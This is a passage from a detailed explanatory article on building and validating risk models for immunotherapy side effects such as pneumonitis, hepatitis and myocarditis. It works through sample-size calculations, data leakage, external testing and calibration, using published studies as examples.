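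Autoantibodies, which are antibodies against a person's own tissues, are easier to obtain. Many hospital laboratories can test for thyroid autoantibodies, which are more common in people who later develop thyroiditis. But thyroiditis is seldom severe, so the result would rarely change a treatment decision. Of the 50 studies of pneumonitis risk factors that Chen and colleagues reviewed, only two used antibody measurements and two used genetics.

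A genetic test has the advantage that a patient needs it only once. Researchers have linked variants near IL7, a gene for a protein that helps T cells survive, to a higher rate of irAEs. But a single variant may predict little on its own. For example, if 15% of patients carried a variant that doubled their risk, and 10% of all patients had a severe irAE, the risk would be about 17% for carriers and 9% for everyone else. Roughly three quarters of severe irAEs would occur in noncarriers.

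### Doctors' notes

Clinical notes describe symptoms and general fitness that the coded parts of a record often leave out. A language model could extract these details from notes written before treatment for use in a risk model. The closest published test is *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* (2026), which used language models to extract information from clinical notes to predict survival.

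The 2026 studies of language models for side effects mostly cover detection rather than forecasting. Bejan and colleagues and Gallifant and colleagues tested systems that find irAEs a doctor has already written about. *AI tools may support improved detection of immunotherapy toxicities*, an Oncology News article on a 2026 review of the field, likewise links language tools with detection and other machine-learning models with risk estimates. No published study appears to have tested whether a language model can forecast a severe irAE from notes written before the first dose. For now, language models help forecasting mainly by providing better labels.

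### How the Vanderbilt team built its models

In *Prediction of Effectiveness and Toxicities of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors*, Lippenszky, Mittendorf and colleagues (2024) built four models from the routine records of 2,230 Vanderbilt patients who had received a checkpoint inhibitor by the end of 2018. The patients had many types of cancer, most often melanoma (37.8%) or lung cancer (27.3%). There was one model for each of hepatitis, colitis, pneumonitis and survival to one year, so that a doctor could weigh a patient's likely harm against the likely benefit.

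The team made each prediction at the start of treatment. A model needs the same set of inputs for every patient, but one patient may have had a single blood test in the previous year and another forty. The team therefore summarised each laboratory measurement over a fixed window of between 60 and 365 days. A longer window leaves fewer blanks but includes older results, which may not reflect the patient's current state. Follow-up models from the same group, described in *External validation of machine learning models to predict efficacy and toxicity* (Kiss, Lippenszky and colleagues, 2023), used 120 days for blood tests and a year for other data such as diagnoses and medicines.

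Each patient then received a yes or no label for each outcome over the first year. In the follow-up models, a patient was labeled as having hepatitis if any liver enzyme rose above three times the upper limit of normal. A computer can apply this rule to every patient without anyone reading the clinical notes, but the rule also counts liver damage from other drugs or from cancer in the liver. The threshold is also low for a severe side effect. On the CTCAE scale, grade 2 begins at three times the limit for the main liver enzymes, and grade 3 begins at five times. A high predicted risk from such a model is therefore a warning of abnormal liver tests, which many patients never notice.

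The team randomly assigned 80% of patients (about 1,784) to training and kept 20% (about 446) for testing. They chose a random forest, a collection of decision trees, as the model.

A decision tree sorts patients with a series of yes/no questions. Take 1,000 imaginary patients, 50 of whom have hepatitis. The computer tries each input and each possible cut-off, and keeps the question that best separates patients with hepatitis from the rest. A common score for how mixed a group is, where p is the share with the event, is

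2 × p × (1 − p)

The score for all 1,000 patients is 0.095. Suppose 30 of the 200 patients on two drugs have hepatitis, as do 20 of the 800 on one drug. Splitting on the number of drugs lowers the average score to 0.090. Splitting on sex, with 31 cases among 600 men and 19 among 400 women, leaves it at 0.095, so the computer splits on the number of drugs. It then searches for the best split within each group. Of the 200 patients on two drugs, 80 might have had a raised liver enzyme before treatment, 20 of them with hepatitis. A new patient on two drugs with a raised liver enzyme before treatment would then get a predicted risk of 20 in 80, or 25%.

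If the questions continue until each group holds one or two people, the tree memorises its training patients. Changing a few of those patients can also produce quite a different tree. A random forest reduces both problems by averaging hundreds or thousands of trees. The computer grows each tree from a random sample of the training patients and, at each question, chooses from a random handful of the inputs. The trees make different mistakes, so many of the mistakes cancel out in the average, but it is hard to trace why a patient received a particular risk.

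| Vanderbilt model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Colitis | 0.755 |
| Survival to one year | 0.752 |
| Pneumonitis | 0.739 |
| Hepatitis | 0.729 |

Vanderbilt's own article describes this as 70 to 80 percent accurate, which misreads the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk. If 4% of patients have pneumonitis, a model that predicts no pneumonitis for every patient is 96% accurate but identifies none of the cases.

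The AUCs are also too uncertain to justify three decimal places. At a rate of 4%, the 446 test patients would include about 18 with pneumonitis, and the true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.87. The models may also be ranking patients partly by drug, because about a fifth received a higher-risk CTLA-4 drug. Comparing the models with a simple rule that uses only the drug and the cancer type would show what the other inputs add. An important point in the approach's favour is that the follow-up models kept most of their performance in Essen, Germany.

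### How many patients a model needs

Any model overfits to some degree, meaning that it picks up patterns that exist only by chance in its training patients. Overfitting makes the model look better on those patients than it will on new ones, and it makes high predicted risks too high and low ones too low. It gets worse with more inputs and with fewer patients who had the side effect being predicted.

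The statistician Richard Riley and colleagues have published criteria for the minimum number of patients. The criteria apply to regression models, which multiply each input by a number and add up the results:

log odds of the event = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each b is a parameter that the computer has to estimate. Age as a straight-line effect needs one, and a choice between four cancer types needs three. Inputs that the team tries and later drops count too. The criterion that usually demands the most patients is

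n = P ÷ [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R² ÷ S)]

Here P is the number of parameters. S is the expected shrinkage, the factor by which the estimated effects must be multiplied to suit new patients. A value of 1 would mean no overfitting, and Riley and colleagues recommend at least 0.9. R² measures how much of the variation in patients' outcomes the model explains. When no earlier model gives a value, they suggest using 15% of the highest R² possible at the given event rate.

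For an event with a risk of 5% and a model with 20 parameters, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The highest possible R² is 1 − (0.05^0.05 × 0.95^0.95)², which is 0.328.
2. Fifteen percent of 0.328 is 0.0492.
3. n = 20 ÷ [−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.0492 ÷ 0.9)], which is about 3,560 patients.
4. At a risk of 5%, those patients would include 178 with the event.

The answer changes a lot with the event rate. With everything else the same:

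| Risk of the event | Patients needed | Patients with the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,200 | 112 |
| 5% | 3,560 | 178 |
| 10% | 2,410 | 241 |
| 20% | 1,800 | 359 |

The other criteria require fewer patients here. One is to estimate the overall risk to within five percentage points, which takes only 73 patients. That margin is far too wide when the risk is 5%, and narrowing it to one point raises the number to about 1,825.

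By the same formula, the 1,784 Vanderbilt training patients would support about 10 parameters for an event with a 5% risk. Random forests don't have parameters in this sense, but they generally need more patients than regression does, so the Vanderbilt models were probably built on too few patients for the rarer irAEs. Park and colleagues had only 397 patients, 212 of whom had the event, and started with 2,438 candidate inputs. They also rejected any model with an AUC of 0.9 or more as overfitted, but a model is overfitted when it performs worse on new patients than on those used to fit it, which can happen at any AUC.

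The 48-patient CT study is an extreme case. Tan and colleagues used nine clinical inputs as well as the scans. By the formula, a regression model with only those nine inputs would need about 670 patients if half of them had the event. It would still need about 170 if the inputs explained half of the maximum R², which would be exceptional. A network that takes a three-dimensional scan as input has far more parameters to fit.

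Tan and colleagues tested their model by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the patients into five groups, trains the model on four, tests it on the fifth and repeats this until every group has been tested. The method is sound if nobody uses the test results to make choices about the model. But the team chose two of the model's settings by trying several values and keeping the best performer, and had no other patients to check the result on. They also compared eight versions of the model, with AUCs from 0.701 to 0.918, and reported the highest in the abstract.

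The sample had other problems. All 24 patients with pneumonitis were men, compared with 18 of the 24 without it, so a model could perform better by detecting a patient's sex. The 24 comparison patients were randomly selected from about 270 without pneumonitis, which made the condition look far more common than it is. The reported positive predictive value was 94%, but at the true rate of about 10%, the reported sensitivity and specificity of 92% would give about 56%. Making a rare event look common also inflates the predicted risks unless the team corrects them.

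### Common errors in published studies

Chen and colleagues, from the University of Cambridge and the drug company AstraZeneca, reviewed 51 studies of pneumonitis risk published up to September 2022. They judged only two to have a low risk of bias, and both looked for risk factors without building a model. Three studies built a prediction model, and the reviewers judged all three to have a high risk of bias in the analysis.

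The most common way to choose inputs was to test them one at a time and keep those with a small p-value. Of 31 studies that analysed several factors together, 21 relied on this method at least in part. It can discard a factor that matters only in combination with another. In one of the reviewed studies, existing lung disease seemed unrelated to symptomatic pneumonitis until the researchers accounted for whether cancer had spread to the lungs.

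Testing factors one at a time also lets useless ones into the model. With 20 useless factors that are unrelated to each other, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the p < 0.05 test. Eleven studies tested more than 20 factors without correcting for this. Chen and colleagues suggest either stepwise selection, which adds or removes factors one by one, or the lasso, a form of regression that shrinks weak effects to zero. Stepwise selection has much the same weakness as testing factors one at a time. It's better to pick a short list from medical knowledge before looking at the outcomes, and to use the lasso if the list is still too long.

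More than half of the risk-factor studies (28 of 50) cut continuous values into categories. Splitting patients at a neutrophil-to-lymphocyte ratio of 5, for example, puts patients at 4.9 and 5.1 in different groups while treating patients at 5.1 and 15 as identical. Five studies made this worse by choosing the cut-off that best separated patients in their own data, which is likely to work less well in other data. Keeping the original number, and letting its effect follow a smooth curve if necessary, avoids both problems.

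Missing data received little attention. Twenty-two studies reported some, and their worst-affected input was missing for a median of 17% of patients and for as many as 65%. Thirteen of these studies dropped every patient with a missing value. If five inputs are each missing at random for 10% of patients, this leaves only 59% of patients. Values are also rarely missing at random. Doctors order a troponin test when they are worried about the heart, so a model built only on patients with a result would be based on an unusually ill group. None of the studies checked whether missing values were related to patients' other characteristics.

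Teams usually handle missing values with multiple imputation. They make several copies of the dataset, fill the blanks in each copy with different plausible values based on the patient's other data, fit the model to each copy and combine the results. They also have to decide what the model will do when a value is missing in the clinic, where there may be no time to wait for it.

Only one of the three prediction models had held-out patients, whom the researchers set aside and didn't use for any choice about the model. For another, the researchers used all 164 patients to select the inputs. Any later test on some of the same patients would overstate the model's performance, because their data had already influenced the choice of inputs. This mistake can produce a high AUC even from a few dozen patients and thousands of random measurements. Every step that uses the outcome, including choosing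 the inputs, cut-offs and settings, has to be repeated inside each round of cross-validation.

These habits persist. *Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity* (2026) found six studies with 53 models for heart and circulation problems of all kinds. Two of the studies cut every continuous input into categories, and 49 of the 53 models had no clearly stated time window.

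### Inputs that leak the answer

An input leaks when it contains information that the clinic would not have when the prediction is made. Leakage can produce an excellent AUC, even in a study with many patients and careful statistics, but the model then fails in use.

Zhang and colleagues built a model to predict any irAE from the clinical and blood data of 84 lung cancer patients, and it had an AUC of 0.897. Five of its eight inputs were blood results from after treatment had started. These came from the time of the irAE in patients who had one, and from the last blood test after more than 10 cycles in the others. One of the five was C-reactive protein, which rises with inflammation, so the model could partly detect irAEs that were already under way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these blood results may be consequences of the irAE. The model is therefore unsuitable for the early warning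 they propose.

The Korean model of blood toxicity, a random forest by Park and colleagues, predicted severe falls in red cells, white cells or platelets with an AUC of 0.88. Among its most important inputs were oxygen, piperacillin/tazobactam (an antibiotic given through a vein) and furosemide (a drug that removes excess fluid). Patients who need these are often seriously ill, so it matters a great deal when the hospital gave them.

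According to the methods, age and sex are the only inputs that date from the first dose, although the paper describes the patients, including their other medicines, as they were at that time. Diagnoses run from a year before the first dose to the end of follow-up. Drugs and procedures run from the first dose until the severe event or, for patients without one, the end of the study. The team applied a filter to keep out anything recorded after the event. But a doctor cannot know on the first day that a patient will need oxygen two months later, so these inputs leak later information into a prediction made at the start of treatment.

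Some of these drugs may reflect treatment for the event itself. Doctors give piperacillin/tazobactam to patients who have a fever and very few white cells, and they sometimes give furosemide with a blood transfusion. If doctors started the antibiotic shortly before the laboratory reported the low count, it would pass the filter. The periods of data collection also differ in length, because patients with an event stop contributing data on the day it happens and the others continue to the end of the study.

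The label is another reason for doubt, because most of the severe events it counts probably had a cause other than immunotherapy, such as the cancer or other treatment. More than half of the patients (53%) had a severe event, while Park and colleagues cite earlier estimates of 0.04% to 3.6% for immune-related blood toxicity. The team says it could not reliably tell the causes apart, so the model may mainly identify very ill patients.

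A model that updates its predictions during treatment can legitimately use oxygen and antibiotics as inputs. The team would have to fix the prediction dates in advance, as Gong and colleagues did with their 21-day schedule, and use only what was in the record on each date. To check a finished model for leakage, a team can list its strongest inputs with the date of the latest value used for each patient, remove any input with values dated after the prediction, and refit. This check would leave three of the eight inputs in the model by Zhang and colleagues: albumin, creatinine and the ratio of two kinds of T cell, all measured before treatment.

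## Testing the model on patients from elsewhere

A model can work well in the hospital where researchers built it and fail in another. Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners, laboratory tests and record-keeping, and a model may depend on any of these without anyone noticing. *Causal AI for cancer immunotherapy*, a review, also lists differences in access to treatment, in how often doctors order scans and in how they manage side effects. To find out whether a model still works elsewhere, a team has to run it, unchanged, on patients from another place and compare its predictions with what happened to them.

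### Five groups of test patients

The table lists the groups on which teams test their models, from the weakest test to the strongest.

| Test patients | Problems the test can reveal |
|---|---|
| The patients who supplied the training data | Almost none |
| Held-out patients from the same hospital and years | Overfitting |
| Later patients from the same hospital | New drugs, new laboratory methods, changes in who gets treatment |
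| Patients from another hospital | Dependence on local scanners, tests, records or referrals |
| Patients from another country | Dependence on one population, health system or set of approved drugs |

Researchers call a score on the training patients "apparent performance". Overfitting nearly always makes it too high. Testing on held-out patients corrects for this, but those patients saw the same doctors and were scanned on the same machines as the training patients. In their 48-patient CT study, Tan and colleagues tested only on held-out patients, using cross-validation.

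Cao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Development of an online prediction tool for immunotherapy-related adverse events*, tested their model on later patients at Chaohu Hospital in Hefei, China. The model predicts an irAE of any grade in advanced lung cancer from four blood results, general fitness and any history of diabetes. Its AUC was 0.855 in 125 held-out patients treated up to October 2023, and 0.801 in 130 patients from the following year. Both groups attended the same hospital, so the drop is due to changes over time or to chance.

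In *Development and external validation of an interpretable deep learning model*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) present a model that predicts whether patients with liver cancer will have an irAE of grade 2 or higher within three months of starting atezolizumab with bevacizumab, a drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels. They built it on 453 patients at a cancer hospital in Harbin, in north-east China, and tested it on 201 patients from two other hospitals, one in Harbin and one in Chongqing, in the south-west.

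The model's AUC was 0.849 on the training patients and 0.78 at the other hospitals. To estimate how much of this fall came from overfitting, the team refitted the model to 500 random samples of the training patients and compared each refitted model's AUC on its own sample with its AUC on the full training group. The average gap was 0.026, which lowers the training AUC to 0.823. By this estimate, overfitting accounts for roughly a third of the fall, and the rest comes from differences between hospitals or from chance. The method probably missed some of the overfitting, because the team reused the settings it had already chosen on the full training group.

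Pan and colleagues fitted other types of model to the same data, including XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. The model they chose was TabNet, a neural network designed for tables of data. Both had an AUC of 0.85 on the training patients, but at the other hospitals XGBoost fell to 0.69 and TabNet to 0.78. The team took these outside results into account when it chose TabNet, so the 0.78 is also slightly too high. An unbiased test would need another group of patients who had played no part in the choice.

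A model's AUC can fall at a new hospital even when its predictions are still correct. Suppose 1,000 patients start treatment, 200 on two drugs with a 55% risk of a severe irAE and 800 on one drug with a 15% risk. A model that predicts exactly these two risks has an AUC of 0.68. At a hospital that gives everyone one drug, the model predicts 15% for every patient, and 15% of them have a severe irAE. Its predictions are correct, but its AUC is 0.5 because it cannot rank patients who all have the same predicted risk. Anyone comparing AUCs between hospitals should therefore check whether one group of patients is more uniform than the other.

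Many teams never test their models on patients from elsewhere. *AI-driven dual-task prediction model* describes a CT-based model for lung cancer. The team cites ethics approvals and technical barriers as the reasons it didn't test the full model elsewhere. It did check one input, a nutrition index, in outside patients, which is useful but doesn't show how the whole model would perform.

### The Vanderbilt approach in Essen

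Kiss and colleagues ran one of the largest external tests so far. They applied models they had built on Vanderbilt patients in Tennessee to 4,257 patients at University Hospital Essen in Germany. Three models predicted hepatitis within six weeks, 90 days and one year of starting treatment. The other three predicted survival beyond 100 days, one year and three years. All six were random forests that used age, laboratory values, past medicines and diagnosis codes.

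To test the models in another country, the team packed them into containers, which are bundles of software that run the same way on any computer. It extracted the German patients' data from a database in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health records. A common format makes the test fairer, because a mistake in converting a laboratory unit or matching a drug name would make a sound model look bad.

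In the training data, the models reached AUCs of up to 0.81 for hepatitis and 0.79 for survival. In Essen, they kept at least 86% of their performance for hepatitis and 90% for survival, and the short-term models lost the least. Kiss and colleagues conclude that the models generalised well.

The percentages make the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not 0. Keeping 86% of an AUC of 0.81 would leave 0.70, so the part above chance would shrink from 0.31 to 0.20, a loss of more than a third. A model that fell from 0.81 to guessing would still have kept 62% of its AUC. For survival, the part above chance would fall from 0.29 to 0.21, a loss of about a quarter. These are worst cases, since the best model may have kept more than the minimum.

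Some of that loss may come from the comparison itself, which starts from scores in the training data, and these tend to be too high. The earlier Vanderbilt model for hepatitis within a year had an AUC of 0.729 on held-out patients, and 0.70 in Essen would be only slightly lower. So the models probably did work fairly well on the German patients, but they were never as good as 0.81 suggests.

The liver-enzyme rule for hepatitis also made the test easier to run, because both hospitals could apply it without relying on local diagnosis codes. The rule still depends partly on local practice, because a hospital that tests blood more often will find more raised enzymes.

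### CIPHER, a CT model tested at a second hospital

Scans are harder to move between hospitals than blood results, because machines and settings change how an image looks. A team at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, Texas, had its network study a very large number of scans before it used any record of side effects. The model, which the team published in September 2026, estimates the risk of pneumonitis in people with lung cancer from the CT scan they have before treatment. The ASCO Post's *Lung Cancer AI Model May Predict Pneumonitis Risk From Immunotherapy* (2026) describes how the team built and tested the model, called CIPHER:

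1. **Pretraining.** The network studied 590,284 CT slices from 2,500 people with lung cancer, without any information on side effects. In one exercise, masked autoencoding, the computer hides parts of an image and the network learns to fill them in. In another, contrastive learning, the network learns to tell whether two altered images came from the same original. Both teach it what lung tissue looks like.
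2. **Fine-tuning.** The team adjusted the network on scans from 254 people who had received immunotherapy and had not developed pneumonitis.
3. **Internal testing.** Another 93 patients, 33 of whom developed pneumonitis, served as the validation set. AUCs in the internal groups ranged from 0.77 to 0.85.
4. **External testing.** The team ran CIPHER on 116 patients from Johns Hopkins, in Baltimore, 20 of whom developed pneumonitis. The AUC was 0.83.

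Fine-tuning on unaffected patients alone is unusual. It suggests that the network learns the range of appearances in lungs that tolerate the drug and scores other scans by how far they fall outside it. This fits senior researcher Jia Wu's comment that the team did not design the model to look for pneumonitis itself. The method also let the team keep all 33 of its cases for testing.

The Johns Hopkins results were as follows.

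| | Pneumonitis | No pneumonitis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 80 | 84 |
| Total | 20 | 96 | 116 |

CIPHER's sensitivity was 80% and its specificity 83%. The team compared it with a radiomics model, which measures the texture and shape of tissue with fixed formulas and had a sensitivity of 85% but a specificity of only 45.8%. The radiomics model found one more case than CIPHER and raised 36 more false alarms.

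The AUC at Johns Hopkins is within the range from MD Anderson, so the model showed no sign of performing worse there. With only 20 cases, though, the true AUC could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.95, and the true sensitivity anywhere from 56% to 94%. Both hospitals are large American cancer centres, so we don't know how well CIPHER would work in a small hospital with an older scanner. The figures in The ASCO Post cover pneumonitis as a whole, so they don't show how well the model predicts severe cases.

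### Why the rate of the event matters

Half of the patients whom CIPHER flagged at Johns Hopkins developed pneumonitis. A flagged patient elsewhere has the same 50% risk only if pneumonitis is as common there as it was in the Johns Hopkins group, where 17% of patients developed it. The rate was 9.5% among the 347 immunotherapy patients in the team's internal group, and it is about 2.7–5% for PD-1 drugs in general.

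Positive predictive value depends on the rate of the event, which statisticians call its prevalence:

PPV = sensitivity × rate ÷ [sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)]

If 5% of patients develop pneumonitis, that is 50 in every 1,000, and CIPHER will flag 40 of them. It will also flag one in six of the other 950, or 158 people. Of the 198 flagged patients, 40 (20%) will develop pneumonitis. The table gives the same calculation for other rates.

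| Rate of pneumonitis | Flagged, per 1,000 patients | Flagged and develop it | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 276 | 138 | 50% |
| 10% | 230 | 80 | 35% |
| 5% | 198 | 40 | 20% |
| 2.7% | 184 | 22 | 12% |

The number of flags changes little, because most are false alarms at any of the lower rates. The flag is still informative at a 5% rate, where flagged patients have a 20% risk, compared with about 1% for the rest (10 of 802).

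A positive predictive value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the event was in the test group. Pan and colleagues also had a value of 50%, with 47 events among 94 flagged patients. Since 29% of their test patients had the event, flagged patients had 1.7 times the average risk, compared with 2.9 times at Johns Hopkins.

These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to another, but they may not. Both could change at a clinic whose patients have milder pneumonitis, or more smoking-related lung damage that never leads to pneumonitis.

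### A clinical model that failed in nearby cities

In *Inferring tumor immune microenvironment-related risk states from pretreatment H&E pathomics*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several models for predicting pneumonitis at three hospitals in one Chinese province, Jiangsu. All the patients had lung cancer, received a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug and were followed for 12 months. One model used microscope slides of the tumour biopsy, which hospitals make routinely to diagnose the cancer. The comparison model used clinical data, including past lung disease, the tumour's PD-L1 level and blood tests. A third used both the slides and the clinical data.

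| Model | AUC, held-out patients | AUC, second hospital | AUC, third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | 0.880 | 0.569 | 0.594 |
| Tissue slides | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.843 |
| Both | 0.930 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

The clinical model did little better than guessing at the other two hospitals. Going by its sensitivity, it found 2 of 10 cases at one and 5 of 12 at the other. The intervals are wide because there were so few cases (0.36 to 0.77 and 0.44 to 0.75), but both upper limits are below 0.88.

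Yuan and colleagues think missing PD-L1 tests are a large part of the explanation. They recorded patients with no result as "not detected", a separate category that included 26% of training patients, 69% at the second hospital and 52% at the third. If doctors at the first hospital tended to skip the test for certain kinds of patient, the model could have used the missing result as a clue. At a hospital where most patients have no result, the same entry carries different information. The patients also differed in fitness and treatment. The share in the poorest fitness category was 29% in training and 57% at both outside hospitals, and 75% of patients at the third hospital received a checkpoint inhibitor alone, compared with 40% in training.

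The slide model did much better. A network first scores small squares of tissue, more than 12 million in all, and a second program combines each patient's scores into one prediction. The network's AUC for single squares fell from about 0.93 on held-out patients to between 0.60 and 0.72 at the other hospitals. Yuan and colleagues argue that combining many squares per patient cancels out local quirks such as differences in staining, which is plausible. But the team scanned every hospital's slides on the same type of machine with the same settings, so the test did not cover differences in scanning, which would matter in practice.

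The slide model also caught every case at both outside hospitals. But the two hospitals together had only 22 cases, and a model with a true sensitivity of 90% would catch all 22 about one time in ten.

The study lists 129 training patients, 56 held-out patients and 51 at the second hospital, but the published accuracy, sensitivity and specificity cannot come from groups of those sizes. They fit 81, 36 and 42 patients instead. Only the third hospital's results match its listed 60 patients. The team may have dropped some patients from the final analysis, but until someone explains the gap, the AUCs are less reliable than their three decimal places suggest. The clinical model's failure is still a useful warning, since Pan and colleagues saw a similar drop in performance with XGBoost, but the slide model's success needs an independent test.

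### Eighty-four models for heart damage

*Prediction models for immune checkpoint inhibitor-related cardiovascular toxicity*, a review published in August 2026, covers 23 studies with 84 models. Of these, 71 predict who will have a heart or circulation problem, 11 predict how patients fare afterwards and two grade the severity of myocarditis. Only seven of the 84 models had an external test, and the AUCs in those tests ranged from 0.549 to 0.949.

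The range combines models for different complications, tested in different ways. Three of the seven are older blood clot risk scores that a hospital in Chengdu tested on lung cancer patients, and one of these had the 0.549. A fourth, also for clots, was tested on later patients from its own hospital, which many researchers would not call external. The 0.949 is for a model of severe myocarditis from three Chinese hospitals. The widest test was of a score for complications in people who already have myocarditis. Its developers used records from 127 institutions in 17 countries and tested it on patients in Paris and Boston, where its AUC-like measure was between 0.63 and 0.75.

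Models that predict myocarditis itself show a similar pattern. Eight models from studies of one to three hospitals had internal AUCs between 0.844 and 0.942, while two models from an insurance database that covers 485 hospitals scored below 0.7. The small studies may have overfitted. The insurance models may also have had poor labels, because their myocarditis cases were identified by diagnosis codes. Both explanations are probably partly true.

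The reviewers recommend at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it for an external test. Most of the tests they found fell short. Twenty-two of the 23 studies used old records, and the teams checked calibration for only 20 of the 84 models.

The reviewers judged every model to have a high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study could have distorted its results. They used PROBAST+AI, a tool for assessing prediction models that use regression or machine learning. It leads reviewers through four areas:

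- **Participants and data sources:** whether the patients resemble those the model is for.
- **Predictors:** whether the team measured the inputs in the same way for everyone, and before the outcome.
- **Outcome:** whether the team defined the event well and judged it without knowing the inputs.
- **Analysis:** whether there were enough patients, and whether the team handled missing data, overfitting and testing properly.

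The assessment separately covers applicability, which is how well the study matches the patients and setting the reader has in mind. A serious fault in one area is enough to rate a model as high risk overall. This standard is strict, and when every model is rated high risk, the rating can't distinguish a nearly sound model from a hopeless one. A high-risk rating means that nobody can tell from the study whether the model works, not that the model fails. The review by Chen and colleagues of 51 pneumonitis studies, described in the previous section, was almost as severe.

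TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what a paper on a prediction model should report, such as where the patients came from, how the team handled missing values and how a reader can obtain the model. A team can follow it fully and still have a poor model, but readers will be able to see why. TRIPOD+AI is most useful to researchers planning a study and PROBAST+AI to readers judging one, but neither replaces an external test.

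### Patients missing from the data

Nineteen of the 23 heart studies came from China, and the others from the United States, Japan and one international group. CIPHER was tested at two American hospitals, and Pan, Yuan, Cao and their colleagues all worked in China. Earlier scan-based studies of risk factors for pneumonitis relied mostly on Japanese patients. Regions such as Africa, South Asia and Latin America hardly appear in these studies. Hospitals there may use different drugs, have fewer scanners and see patients at a later stage of the disease.

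There appears to be almost no evidence on whether irAE models work less well for particular ethnic groups. The question matters for models that use genetic data. ReachMD's *Stratifying ICI-P Risk in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* describes research at MD Anderson that combines CT findings with a variant of MUC5B, a gene for a protein in lung mucus, to estimate the risk of pneumonitis. The variant is fairly common in people of European descent and rare in people of East Asian or African descent. Even if it predicts pneumonitis well in the first group, it would give doctors almost no information about most patients in the other two groups.

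**Sex.** Women made up 15% of the patients from whom Cao and colleagues built their lung cancer model, 15% in the tissue-slide study and 19% in the liver cancer study. Lung and liver cancer are more common in men in China, which partly explains the imbalance, but the models were still built on few women. Pan and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.81 across subgroups by sex, age, liver function and cancer stage, with no subgroup clearly worse than the others. But if women were also 19% of their 201 test patients, there were only about 38 women, with around 10 events among them. In a group that small, a large drop in performance could go undetected.

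**Cancer type and health.** Lung cancer dominates the research, and people with rarer cancers appear mainly in mixed groups such as the one in Essen. Studies also exclude some of the patients doctors worry about most. Pan and colleagues left out anyone with a liver transplant or a severe autoimmune disease, so their model provides no guidance for people whose immune system already attacks their own tissue.

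Combining a CTLA-4 drug with a PD-1 drug causes the most severe irAEs, so patients who take both have the most to gain from a good prediction. But Yuan and colleagues had no patients on CTLA-4 drugs, because China had not approved one when their project began. Pan and colleagues studied a single combination, which did not include a CTLA-4 drug.

The clearest evidence that a model can fail in a new drug group comes from radiotherapy. *Adapting federated radiomics models for radiation pneumonitis prediction* describes a model that predicts lung inflammation after chest radiation. The team used federated learning, in which each hospital trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting adjustments, so patient data stay in the hospital. The AUC was 0.77 in patients who had not received a checkpoint inhibitor and 0.43 in patients who had. An AUC below 0.5 means the model ranked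 patients in the wrong order more often than in the right one.

When the team refitted the model on patients who had received checkpoint inhibitors, the AUC rose to 0.76. That score came from the same hospital as the refitting data, so the 0.75 at another hospital is better evidence of how the model performs elsewhere. Radiation pneumonitis is a different illness from an irAE, but a model built only on PD-1 patients carries the same risk of performing worse on patients treated differently. Such a model needs to be tested on people taking two drugs before a clinic uses it for them.

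Testing each group separately takes many patients. At a rate of 5%, it takes 2,000 patients to observe 100 events. If women are 15% of patients, observing 100 events among women takes more than 13,000 patients in total. Essen's 4,257 patients would have about 200 events at that rate, enough for the whole group but not for most subgroups. No single hospital is likely to have enough patients, so hospitals would need to combine their results. Federated learning is one way to do this without moving patient records.

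## Checking that the predicted risks are true, and correcting them

A model can rank patients perfectly and still predict risks that are, on average, ten times too high. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will develop myocarditis, and a model gives those 20 a predicted risk of 60% and everyone else 19%. All 20 rank above the other 980, so the AUC is 1. But the predicted risks add up to about 198 cases, and only 20 occur. A clinic could still use the ranking to choose which patients to monitor, but the predicted risks would mislead patients.

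*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of ten-year heart disease risk that researchers tested on 2 million people in the UK. NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so they ranked people about equally well. QRISK2 was well calibrated, while Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors treated every man aged 35 to 74 with a predicted risk above 20%, they would treat 110 in every 1,000 using QRISK2 and 206 using Framingham.

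### Five measures of calibration

Each measure compares a patient's predicted risk, p, with the outcome, y, which is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not. Three of them use log odds, the scale on which regression models add up their inputs:

log odds(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

A risk of 50% has log odds of 0, a risk of 10% has −2.20 and a risk of 90% has +2.20.

| Measure | Formula | Ideal value |
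|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) | number of events ÷ sum of all p | 1 |
| Calibration intercept | the a in: log odds(event) = a + log odds(p) | 0 |
| Calibration slope | the b in: log odds(event) = a′ + b × log odds(p) | 1 |
| Calibration curve | log odds(event) = a″ + f(log odds(p)), where f is a flexible smooth function | the diagonal |
| Brier score | average of (p − y)² | 0 |

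**O/E and the intercept** show whether the predicted risks are right on average. In the myocarditis example, O/E is 20 ÷ 198, or 0.10. If a model gives everyone a risk of 10% and 5% have the event, the intercept is the log-odds of 5% minus the log-odds of 10%, which is −2.94 − (−2.20), or about −0.75. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high on average. Both measures miss errors that cancel out. If everyone's true risk is 10%, and a model gives half the patients 5% and the other half 15%, O/E is 1 and the intercept is 0.

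**The slope** shows whether the predicted risks are too spread out. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low predictions too low, which is the usual result of overfitting. For example, if the slope is 0.5 and the model is right about patients at 15%, a predicted risk of 40% means an actual risk of about 26%, and a predicted 5% means about 9%. The slope does not detect an error that multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount, so a model that triples them can still have a slope of 1.

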